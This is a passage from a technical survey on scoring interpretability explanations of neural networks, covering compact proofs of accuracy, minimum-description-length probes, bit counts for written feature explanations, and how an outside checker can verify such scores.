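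Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. If 10,000 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically around 100 in magnitude, but it could be as large as 10,000. A proof that doesn't account for the errors individually must allow for a sum of 10,000 unless something else rules that out. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a neural network don't accumulate. If so, an explanation could be right about everything that matters to the network's answers and still not lead to a compact proof.

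In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross gives the example of random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly perpendicular to each other. Proving this for a particular set, however, requires comparing every pair. A faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless somebody chose the directions systematically.

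Parts of the network that do nothing also make proofs harder, because a proof has to show that they don't disrupt the behaviour, while an informal explanation can leave them out. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the observation that many parameters are not involved in the computation a network implements.

### Competing explanations of the same networks

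Compact proofs are most useful for choosing between explanations that both seem plausible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used them to compare explanations of small networks. These networks receive two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and have to return the one that has the same effect as performing both in turn.

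In an earlier explanation, Stander and colleagues (2024) observed that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant within certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets, such as all those that move a given object to a given place. Wu and colleagues confirmed this but found that it leaves many weights undetermined. Their explanation also describes how the neurons work together. In a typical case, the weights come from five evenly spaced vectors, which every rearrangement only permutes, and the network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors.

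This structure makes a short proof possible. The program constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, the idealised network is right on all 14,400 pairs of inputs if it is right on one, so a single run is enough to check them all. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than this difference, the real network must be right too.

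Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used each explanation to try to prove a lower bound on their accuracy. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network. The proof based on the five vectors gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half of the 100. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did differ from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs revealed gaps that the earlier descriptions could not, since every network fitted those descriptions. The intervention experiments that Stander and colleagues had used to support their explanation were less discriminating, giving similar results on a network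 for which the explanation could not be true.

Even so, Wu and colleagues don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation contains correct observations, but it scores the same as no explanation at all. Somebody also has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a more skilful translation might give a better bound. In this comparison, Wu and colleagues translated both their own explanation and the one they were criticising.

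### Adding numbers with rectangles

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers, the layers of neurons that make up a large part of most language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that has one. It adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as angles and that the MLP layer doubles these angles, but they had established the doubling only by running all the inputs.

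Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron acts like a rectangle under a curve, and adding up the rectangles gives roughly the area:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies, and the integral runs over angles φ from −π to π. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

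This explanation replaces a check of every input with a single pass through the neurons. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area, whatever a, b and c are. The resulting error bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors partly cancelling between areas where the rectangles are too dense and neighbouring areas where they are too sparse. They don't know how to calculate this cancellation with little computation.

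Of the 151 trained networks, 100 fitted the explanation well enough for further analysis. Where the actual errors were below 10%, the median bound was 40%, while a naive method gave 85%. The explanation therefore shortens the description of the layer. But these bounds cover only the error of the integral, so they do not show that the network as a whole gives the right answers.

### Proofs from trained dictionaries

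All of these proofs required people to write an argument by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. A general procedure could then produce a proof for any model that has a crosscoder. It would bound the error εₗ at layer l using the error at the previous layer:

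εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify an incoming error, and tₗ is the new error from describing the layer's computation with features. If every layer could double the error, an error in the first layer could grow 4,096-fold over the next twelve. The resulting bounds are vacuous for whole models but not within a single MLP layer.

Part of tₗ arises because features interact. An SAE or crosscoder adds its features up independently, but a neuron in the next layer responds to their sum, and its response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. A training penalty on the other features raised this to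 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With a penalty of intermediate strength, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without a penalty. These are measurements of the crosscoder's behaviour, not proven bounds on the model's accuracy.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result about larger models. For a set of inputs that includes synonyms and everything in between, they certify an upper bound on the difference between an activation and its SAE reconstruction. They also search for inputs that make this difference large, which gives a lower bound on its maximum. In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers, so the SAEs do become less faithful, and the rise isn't only due to a looser proof. Including the certified bound in the training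 objective reduced that bound by about 90% for one SAE. The method starts afresh at each layer because current verification tools can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so it sidesteps the problem of accumulating errors.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tackling that problem by adapting renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to determine when small-scale details stop mattering at larger scales. For neural networks, these methods might bound the influence of details that an explanation leaves out. The paper is a research agenda and does not yet give such a bound.

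### Running time is not length in bits

A proof is compact if its program runs quickly, even if the program takes many bits to write. The brute-force program simply runs the model on every sequence and counts the correct answers. It is probably the shortest program in bits, but it produces the longest proof. The cubic and sub-cubic programs are longer but run much faster. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish between an explanation's length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity. Neither measures running time, although they consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations.

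The score also leaves out the work of finding a proof. When a program uses a singular value decomposition, Gross and colleagues count only the operations needed to check that the decomposition is correct. They don't count the argument Q at all, however difficult it is to follow, so a low score doesn't mean that the proof is easy to understand. The proofs also have a small gap, because Q is about exact numbers but computers round. Gross and colleagues leave bounding the rounding error to future work.

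These bounds, often described as worst-case, are on accuracy averaged over all inputs. The proof assumes the worst about the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so an explanation that is right on typical inputs can still score poorly. In the addition network, for example, the integral is accurate to within 5%, but at each of the four frequencies the proof has to allow for an error more than ten times the actual one.

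Gross and colleagues reply that a poor bound points to something the researchers haven't yet understood. If they knew why the errors cancel, they could use that knowledge in the proof. On this view, proofs are hard to scale because large networks are hard to understand. The failed proofs for rearrangement networks support this, since many of them revealed real gaps in the explanation. The reply is weaker for unstructured noise, because there may be nothing further to understand.

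In the AXRP interview, Gross says he has not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling. He suggests altering networks so that what works only on average works systematically. The proof would then be about the altered network, and someone would have to show that this network still does what the original did.

Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is pursuing this idea. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC still aims to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using mathematical rather than verbal explanations. A heuristic estimate could assume that 10,000 unrelated errors add up to about 100 times the size of a single error, as they usually do. Unlike a proof, it would be wrong about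 a network whose errors happened to line up.

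## Bits saved by a concept label or a written explanation

A compact proof covers a network's accuracy on a whole task, but most claims about networks are narrower. A researcher may say that a layer encodes parts of speech, or that one feature fires on the names of cities. A correct claim helps a receiver predict something, and the number of bits it saves can serve as its score.

### Scoring a probe in bits

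Researchers usually test whether a layer encodes a concept by training a probe to predict the concept from the layer's activations while the network stays fixed. They treat high accuracy as evidence that it does, but by 2019 this test had two known problems. Probes did surprisingly well on networks with random weights, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that they could also learn labels with no linguistic meaning.

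*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed evaluating a probe by counting the bits needed to send labels with its help. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a layer's activations for many words, but only the sender has each word's part of speech. With K possible labels and no other knowledge, sending each label takes log₂ K bits. With a probe that gives the right label a probability of p, it takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it.

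Sending the probe's weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take far more bits than the probe could save. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The dataset's 60,000 labels take 199,000 bits without any model, while the weights of one network alone take more than 8.6 million. Voita and Titov therefore used two shorter codes.

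The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as necessary. Sender and receiver first agree on a distribution α over possible weights. The sender then looks for a second distribution β, concentrated on weights that predict the labels well. The description length is

L = KL(β‖α) + the average bits for the labels, with weights drawn from β

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it grows as β becomes narrower or moves away from α. A weight that can take almost any value without harming the predictions adds almost nothing to this term.

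### The prequential code, block by block

The prequential code, which Voita and Titov call the online code, never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed. They divide the labels into S blocks, the first of which has t₁ labels. The description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − log₂ p₁(block 2) − log₂ p₂(block 3) − … − log₂ p_{S−1}(block S)

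where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. In Voita and Titov's main experiment, there are 950,028 words, 45 part-of-speech tags and 11 blocks:

1. The first block is 0.1% of the data, or about 950 words. There is no trained probe yet, so each tag takes log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits, and the block takes about 5,200.
2. Both sides train the same probe on these 950 tags, and the sender uses it to encode the next 950.
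3. Both sides train a new probe on all 1,900 tags and use it for the next 1,900.
4. The amount of data sent keeps roughly doubling. In the last step, a probe trained on half of the data encodes the other half.

For the best layer, the total is 96,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits per tag, compared with 5.2 million bits without a probe. The first thousandth of the tags accounts for more than 5% of the total. A concept that the probe can learn from a few hundred examples therefore gets a much shorter code than one that it learns slowly, even if the final accuracy is the same. (The receiver has to repeat all ten training runs, which matters to anyone who wants to check the number.)

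*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this length depends on the learning algorithm but contains no separate penalty for a complex model. Voita and Titov estimate the model's share of this length by subtracting the bits that the labels would take if the receiver had the final probe from the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

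It is less clear that the difference is the length of a model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that both quantities are only upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly answers this objection by proving that the difference, called the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters. But that length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, so the result doesn't bound the length of the shortest program for the model.

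### Random labels and random weights

Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the first control experiment, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Variational, real | Variational, random | Prequential, real | Prequential, random |
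|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. That is enough to look up a random tag but not always enough to tell a noun from a verb, so accuracy is higher for the random tags. Both codes still rank the two tasks correctly. Voita and Titov write that the random tags take at least twice as many bits, but at layer 0 the ratios are only 1.6 and 1.7.

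Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight of ten probe settings, while code length led to the right one in all ten. The random seed determined whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy, but layer 1 consistently had the shorter code. The variational method also removes unnecessary neurons from the probe. At layer 1, the probe started with 1,000 neurons in each of its two hidden layers and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

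The random tags are still easy to compress, taking 7 to 19 times fewer bits with a probe than without one, because the same words keep recurring. Blier and Ollivier used a stricter control, with a new random label for every image. A network can memorise such labels perfectly, but the variational code for them was no shorter than sending the labels without a model. No other code could do much better, because random labels have no pattern to compress.

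In the second control experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The table shows results for four of their seven tasks, measured with the prequential code on the first layer above the embeddings.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random | Ratio of errors | Ratio of bits |
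|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |

Voita and Titov conclude that code length separates trained from random networks much better than accuracy does. The last two columns, which are not from their paper, make this doubtful. A network with 95.7% accuracy makes nearly twice as many errors as one with 97.8%, even though the accuracies look close. Over all seven tasks, the random network makes 1.2 to 1.95 times as many errors as the trained one and needs 1.3 to 1.9 times as many bits, so the error rate separates the networks about as well as code length does.

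The two codes can also disagree. For the last task in the table, at the second layer, the variational code is shorter for the random network (54,300 bits) than for the trained one (56,800 bits), but the prequential code is shorter for the trained network.

A short code doesn't show where the information came from, either. Encoding parts of speech from the embeddings alone takes 462,000 bits. Using the trained first layer saves 270,000 of these, but a random first layer saves 168,000 just by mixing in the neighbouring words.

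### MDL probes after 2020

Researchers have kept using the method since the ELMo experiments. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender information in language models. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) looks for features of speech sounds and divides the description length without a probe by the length with one, so that languages with different amounts of data can be compared. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses a prequential code on Chronos, a time-series model. It sets a stricter standard for the control task than Voita and Titov did, since it expects a good probe to be unable to compress the control labels at all.

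These scores have other limits. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found that better models had shorter codes overall, but code lengths were indistinguishable among versions of CoVe, an older language encoder, whose prediction losses ranged from 1.9 to 2.5. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) proved that variational code lengths obey the same kind of generalization bound as other probing scores, so using code length doesn't make a small dataset sufficient.

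### When a poor code hides structure

Voita and Titov were surprised that their two codes agreed so well, differing by only 6 to 17% in the random-tag experiment. Blier and Ollivier had found a large gap when they encoded the labels of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes:

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
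| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The paper's text gives 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST. The prequential code, which only reuses ordinary training, was two to five times shorter than the variational code, even though variational training directly minimises its own code length. The networks with the best variational codes also classified new images less accurately. A researcher who used only the variational code might have concluded that the most accurate networks can't compress their data.

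Blier and Ollivier call the cause of the gap an open problem and suggest three possibilities. Training may not find the best β. Even the best β may be poor, because they use a separate normal distribution for each weight, which ignores how the weights depend on each other. Or the ideal code that β approximates, an exact average over all possible weights, may itself be long. They doubt that the choice of α is the cause, since several choices gave similar results. Some of the gap may also reflect better training, because the best variational codes came from small networks, while the best prequential code for CIFAR-10 came from a larger network trained with altered copies of the images and other aids.

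A prequential code can also hide structure, because its total length includes the early predictions, when a large network has seen only a few examples and may do worse than no model at all. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code length took 5,000 examples to match the uniform code's. Switching between models as the data grow reduces this extra length. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports a substantially more efficient code for large networks. The code sends an approximate model trained on a substitute dataset, which takes far fewer bits to describe than the real dataset.

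A large saving is good evidence that the activations contain information about a concept, while a small one may only mean that the code is poor. Neither result shows that the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations, so the Chronos study also uses LEACE, a method that removes any information about a concept that a linear probe could extract.

### A sentence as a code for one feature

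Bits can be counted the same way for a written explanation of a single feature. The receiver has the text and must determine which tokens the feature fires on. The explanation replaces the probe, and knowledge of the language adds no bits because the sender and receiver already share it.

Suppose that a feature fires on 1% of tokens. Without an explanation, its on-off state takes H(0.01) = 0.0808 bits per token. Now add an explanation with a precision and recall of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the tokens it picks out do activate the feature, and that it picks out 80% of those that do. It then sorts the tokens into two groups, and the sender can use a different code for each:

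| The explanation predicts that the feature is | Share of tokens | Share of these on which it fires | Bits per token in the group | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1% | 80% | 0.722 | 0.0072 |
| Off | 99% | 0.2% | 0.0210 | 0.0208 |
| Total | 100% | 1% | | 0.0280 |

The explanation saves 0.0528 bits per token, or about 52,800 bits per million tokens. At 10 bits per word, a 20-word explanation takes about 200 bits, so it saves more bits than it uses after about 3,800 tokens. The improvement in accuracy is small, because the explanation is right on 99.6% of tokens and predicting that the feature never fires, which saves no bits, is already right on 99%.

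On large datasets, MDL penalizes length too little. On a million tokens, a 5,000-word explanation with the same predictions as the 20-word version would take 50,000 bits and still be better than no explanation, although the 20-word version would score better under MDL. Raising recall from 0.80 to 0.81 at the same precision saves about another 810 bits, enough to offset about 80 more words. On a billion tokens, the same improvement would offset about 80,000 words, far more than anyone would read to understand one feature.

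This also weakens the penalty for polysemantic features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) warns that a feature with five unrelated meanings can get a high interpretability score if the explanation is long enough to list them all. Five 20-word descriptions take 800 bits more than one such description does, which is 1.5% of the bits saved in the example.

The penalty is stricter for rare features. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 takes only about 1,470 bits per million tokens to encode without an explanation, so even a perfect explanation would have to be shorter than 147 words to save any bits. But this limit grows with the number of tokens, and the researcher can always run the network on more text. Without a reason to choose a million tokens rather than a billion, adding the two lengths doesn't determine how many errors an extra word must prevent to be worth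 including.

Gauderis and colleagues avoid adding the two lengths by fixing the required faithfulness first. They consider this possible because researchers know exactly what a network computes and don't have to infer it from noisy data. In the example, the shortest explanation with a precision and recall of at least 0.8 would be the best, however many tokens the receiver has to decode. But Gauderis and colleagues also consider the complexity of an explanation subjective, because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, which the convention of ten bits per word ignores.

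### More words in practice

Zhang and Wang tested how much it helps to make explanations longer. They had a language model explain each of 2,240 features, 80 from each of 28 SAEs, under three word limits.

Their test measures how well an explanation helps a judge rank passages by the strength of a feature's response. For each feature, they collect short passages, sort them by response strength, and give the top 20 to the model that writes the explanation. They form three groups from the rest: strong responses, weaker ones, and the weakest, which may include passages where the feature doesn't fire. The same model then acts as the judge. It receives the explanation and one passage from each group, with the most active token highlighted but no activation values, and has to put the three in order. The judge does this 20 times per feature, and the strict ranking accuracy is the share of orderings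 it gets completely right. Random guessing would get one in six right, or about 17%.

| Word limit in the instruction | Average words written | Strict ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Quadrupling the length limit raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. But the explanations grew by only about half, from 23 words to 35, because the model overran the shortest limit and used little more than half of the longest. The experiment therefore can't show what several hundred words would add. Zhang and Wang also used a small model, Mistral-7B, as their standard explainer and judge, and no people took part.

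A simple code converts these results into bits by assuming that the judge's ordering is right with the measured probability and that the five wrong orderings are equally likely. The correct order then takes 1.98 bits with the shortest explanations and 1.89 with the longest, compared with log₂ 6 = 2.58 with no explanation. Over 20 questions, a short explanation of 23 words saves about 12 bits but takes 230 to write down. The 12 extra words in the longest explanations would need more than 1,500 questions to save as many bits as they take. Under MDL, giving no explanation is therefore best for the test itself, but the longest would be best with enough additional questions.

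Zhang and Wang had found that the features contributing most to the total activation get lower scores than the rest, and they originally ran the experiment to test whether the 15-word limit was the cause. It apparently wasn't, since the gap was 4.5 percentage points with the shortest limit, 4.1 with the middle one and 4.8 with the longest.

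## What a checker can verify, and at what cost

In nearly all the work described so far, the researchers who proposed an explanation also scored it. Finding a short description can take months and many training runs. Confirming its score is easier, because an outsider mostly has to decode the description, compare the result with the original and count bits.

Cryptography provides an extreme example. The machine-learning library JAX generates random-looking numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a seed as the key. A million bits of output from a 256-bit seed can be described by the seed and a short program. Anyone given the seed can confirm this almost instantly, but finding the seed from the output alone is infeasible if the encryption is secure.

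### The check, step by step

For a dictionary of activations, a check could go as follows:

1. Before seeing any submission, the checker fixes the decoding language, a limit on decoding time, the measure of error, the tolerance ε and a baseline. The language for an SAE could be "add up dictionary directions in the proportions given by rounded coefficients".
2. The submitter hands over the dictionary and the code. Only then does the checker choose the held-out text.
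3. The submitter encodes the network's activations on this text and sends the message as a file.
4. The checker counts the bits of every part, including the dictionary and any tables the receiver needs.
5. The checker decodes the file, runs the network on the text to get the true activations, and measures the error.
6. If the error is within ε, the checker reports how many bits the message saves over the baseline at the same error.

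The result is a certified upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe these activations to within ε in this language. The bound holds however the submitter found the message, so the checker doesn't need to trust or see the encoder.

The held-out text is usually too short for an SAE's savings to offset the bits needed to send its dictionary. Spread over 26,500 tokens, the GPT-2 SAE's dictionary takes about 5,800 bits per token, more than sending the raw activations. The SAE's coefficients save about 265 bits per token over a simply rounded dense code with the same error, so it takes about 580,000 tokens to offset the dictionary. The checker therefore has to state how many tokens the dictionary is meant to serve. If that is more than the number tested, the reported saving is a statistical estimate, and only the bit count for the tested tokens is certain.

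### The computation a check takes

To decode one token, the checker scales 65 directions with 768 entries each and adds them up, which takes 65 × 768 = 49,920 multiply-adds. To get the true activation, the checker has to run eight of GPT-2's twelve layers, each with about 7.1 million weights. At one multiply-add per weight, this takes about 57 million per token, more than 1,100 times as many as decoding. If ε limits the damage to the network's predictions, the checker has to run all twelve layers and then rerun the last four with the decoded activations, which takes about 190 million in total.

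Even so, checking the reconstruction of a million tokens would take about six seconds on a processor that performs ten trillion multiply-adds per second. Suppose the submitter had trained 20 candidate SAEs on 300 million tokens each. Training an SAE takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, so the search would have taken more than 12,000 times as much computation as the check.

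This advantage disappears when decoding involves training, as it does for a prequential code. *Requential Coding* describes a code for whole networks in which a student network learns from samples drawn from a teacher network, and the receiver has to replay the student's training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the usual estimate that training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations and running it takes about 2N per token. Decoding a network with 124 million weights trained on 10 billion tokens would then take about 30,000 times as many operations as running it on a million tokens.

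Calculating the length of a requential code, without decoding anything, takes 2.33 times the operations and twice the memory of ordinary training. If the teacher's checkpoints already exist, it takes 1.33 times the operations. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) says that neither code naturally gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that training could optimise directly.

### How many tokens to sample

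A checker who can't test every token has to estimate averages from a sample. If the per-token values are independent and lie between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n of them is off by t or more:

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/M²)

To keep this chance below δ, the checker needs

n ≥ (M²/2t²) × ln(2/δ)

tokens. For an error between 0 and 1, an accuracy of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 26,500. Being ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many. Neither the size of the network nor the number of features appears in the formula.

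Message lengths vary over a wider range. If the rules cap each token's message at 6,144 bits, the length of a raw activation with signs, then estimating the average to within 14 bits (1% of the SAE's 1,405) takes about 510,000 tokens. The inequality allows for the worst distribution within that range, and real lengths may vary much less. With a standard deviation of 300 bits, for example, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,000 tokens.

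The formula requires a bounded error, but squared error has no upper limit, so the checker must cap it or count only how often it exceeds a threshold. The formula also requires independent samples. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so a careful checker takes one token from each document and still has to run the network on the text before it. With sequences of 128 tokens, 26,500 samples then mean processing up to 3.4 million tokens. Finally, the formula is for a single submission. To test 100 submissions on the same sample, with a 1% chance that any estimate is off by more than 0.01, the checker needs about 49,500 sampled tokens. If submitters can see their results and try again, it needs even more.

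Sampling reveals little about rare inputs. If an SAE fails completely on one token in a million, a sample of 26,500 tokens has a 97% chance of containing no failures. A sample with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures are rarer than about one in 8,800. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million takes three million tokens without a failure. These numbers apply only to the kind of text the checker sampled. To check a feature that fires on rare, dangerous requests, the checker has to collect such requests deliberately.

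### What no check can certify

Failing to find a shorter description doesn't prove that none exists. For descriptions in a general-purpose language, a theorem by Gregory Chaitin shows that such a proof is usually impossible. Suppose a formal system could prove that every program that prints a particular string is longer than a billion bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this for any string, and print that string. This program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof.

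Every consistent formal system has some limit L such that it can't prove that any particular string needs a description longer than L bits, although nearly all long strings do. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. The GPT-2 SAE needs 1.4 billion bits to describe a million tokens, but with such a limit, nobody could prove that describing them in an unrestricted language takes even 10,000 bits.

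In a restricted language, it can be possible to determine whether a shorter message exists, but doing so may take too long. Even with the dictionary fixed, there are about 2^648 ways to choose 65 of 25,000 features. *Structuring Sparsity* notes that the corresponding choice of blocks is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. An SAE's encoder quickly estimates which features to use instead of searching for the best choice.

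Certified upper bounds on description length don't show which of two dictionaries is better. If one has a certified length of 1,400 bits per token and the other 1,300, a better encoder might still bring the first down to 1,200. The check compares only the submitted messages, and part of the difference in their lengths may come from the encoders rather than the dictionaries.

Description length also doesn't measure whether the features are named correctly. Swapping the labels "animal" and "Tuesday" leaves the message, the decoded vectors and the error unchanged, because the decoder doesn't use the labels. Gauderis and colleagues warn that labels may not reflect what components do unless someone checks them against the components' behaviour. They propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation of a component must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component computes to within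 ε. "A mathematical function" would be a true description but would fail this test. To apply the standard to written labels, a person or another model must turn the words back into a function, and the checker then has to trust that translation.

### Accounting loopholes

Several kinds of accounting can make a description look shorter than it is.

- An uncounted decoder lets a dictionary that copies the data score well. The rule is to count everything the receiver needs that depends on the network or the data. This includes code tables. The entropy calculation of Ayonrinde and colleagues assumes that the receiver knows how often each feature takes each value. For 25,000 features with 128 values each, at 10 bits per frequency, the tables take 32 million bits. That is 32 bits per token over a million tokens, but 3,200 over 10,000.
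- Extra precision can hide information. A single coefficient with 5,376 binary digits can hold an entire activation, and a decoder that unpacked it would have an L0 of 1. The rule is to count every digit sent, in the dictionary as well as the coefficients, and to measure the error after rounding.
- A baseline held to a stricter error makes any lossy code look good, as in the comparison of the GPT-2 SAE with lossless activations. The rule is to give both codes the same tolerance, as *Structuring Sparsity* does.
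- A length calculated from a formula may not match any message that somebody could send. The rule is to produce the file and count its bits.
- A code chosen after seeing the data can be fitted to that data. The rule is to fix the code first or pay for the choice. Picking the best of 1,024 codes afterwards adds 10 bits, whereas fitting new frequency tables to the test data adds the full length of the tables.

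The fourth rule matters for some of the most careful work. *Structuring Sparsity*, for example, estimates most of its lengths from variances. The standard formula for the best possible code assigns zero bits to any component of the residual whose variance is below the tolerated error δ. Fel and colleagues use a smoother version, which avoids jumps but assigns some bits to these components too. If all 768 components had a variance of 0.3δ, the standard formula would give zero bits and the smoother one about 145, nearly as many as it takes to name 16 active blocks out of 8,192. Without an actual message, it is hard to tell which number is closer to the truth.

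The requential code allows a more explicit count. Sending the samples for one training step takes K + log₂(1 + K) + 4 bits on average, plus a small constant, where K is the divergence between teacher and student on that step. In practice, researchers add up only the K terms. This is safe for large batches, since the other two terms add only 14 bits when K is 1,000. But if K were 5, they would add 6.6 bits and more than double the length. The simpler prequential estimate of a network's length has a different gap. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that a program of the estimated length, even if it exists, isn't guaranteed to run as fast as the original training.

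### The scores compared

The scores for weights, behaviour and labels require different checks.

| Score | What the checker checks | Computation | Kind of guarantee | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for a sparse dictionary | Decoded activations and the length of the message | About 50,000 multiply-adds per token for the GPT-2 SAE, plus running the network | Average over sampled tokens | That the sample resembles the inputs of interest |
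| Active weight components | That the components add up to the weights, and that the output survives deletions | One pass over the weights, then one run per input for each deletion tested | Exact for the sum; for deletions, only those tested | That the search would have found the harmful deletions |
| Edges in a pruned circuit | The loss on a task with all other nodes frozen | One run per example | Average over examples, for one set of deletions | That freezing the other nodes is a fair test |
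| Compact proof | A lower bound on accuracy | 2^21 to 2^25 operations for the networks that find the largest of four numbers | Worst case for the unexplained parts, averaged over all inputs | The general argument, the run of the program, and the rounding |
| Prequential code for a probe | The number of bits for the labels | Repeating every training run | Exact for the labels sent | That both sides can reproduce the training identically |
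| Written explanation of a feature | Predictions of where the feature fires | One judgement per question | Average over sampled passages | The person or model that makes the predictions |

Only the compact proof covers inputs that nobody ran. Checking it also takes little computation for small networks. The longer of the two programs in this range takes less than a third of the operations needed to run eight layers of GPT-2 on a single token. But somebody has to write and verify the general argument first, and Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors can compound until the bound is too loose to be informative. A dictionary check scales much more easily because the claim being checked is weaker.

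With a prequential code, the receiver's trained model must give exactly the same probabilities as the sender's, because even a small difference in rounding can make the rest of the message unreadable. A checker who only wants to confirm the approximate length can tolerate such differences, but won't have decoded the message.

### Short descriptions that are slow to decode

Limiting the decoding time closes a loophole that no bit count can close. A sender could transmit the text that GPT-2 was reading, together with the part of GPT-2 that computes the activations. The text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, since the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The first eight layers and the embeddings have about 96 million weights, or 1.5 billion bits at 16 bits each. Over 100 million tokens, the total is about 31 bits per token, compared with 1,407 for the SAE and its dictionary, and there is no error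 beyond rounding. From about one million tokens onwards, this message is shorter than the SAE's. It is a perfectly valid description of the activations, but it only hands the receiver the network that needed explaining. (A receiver with the training data could even replace the weights with a training script.)

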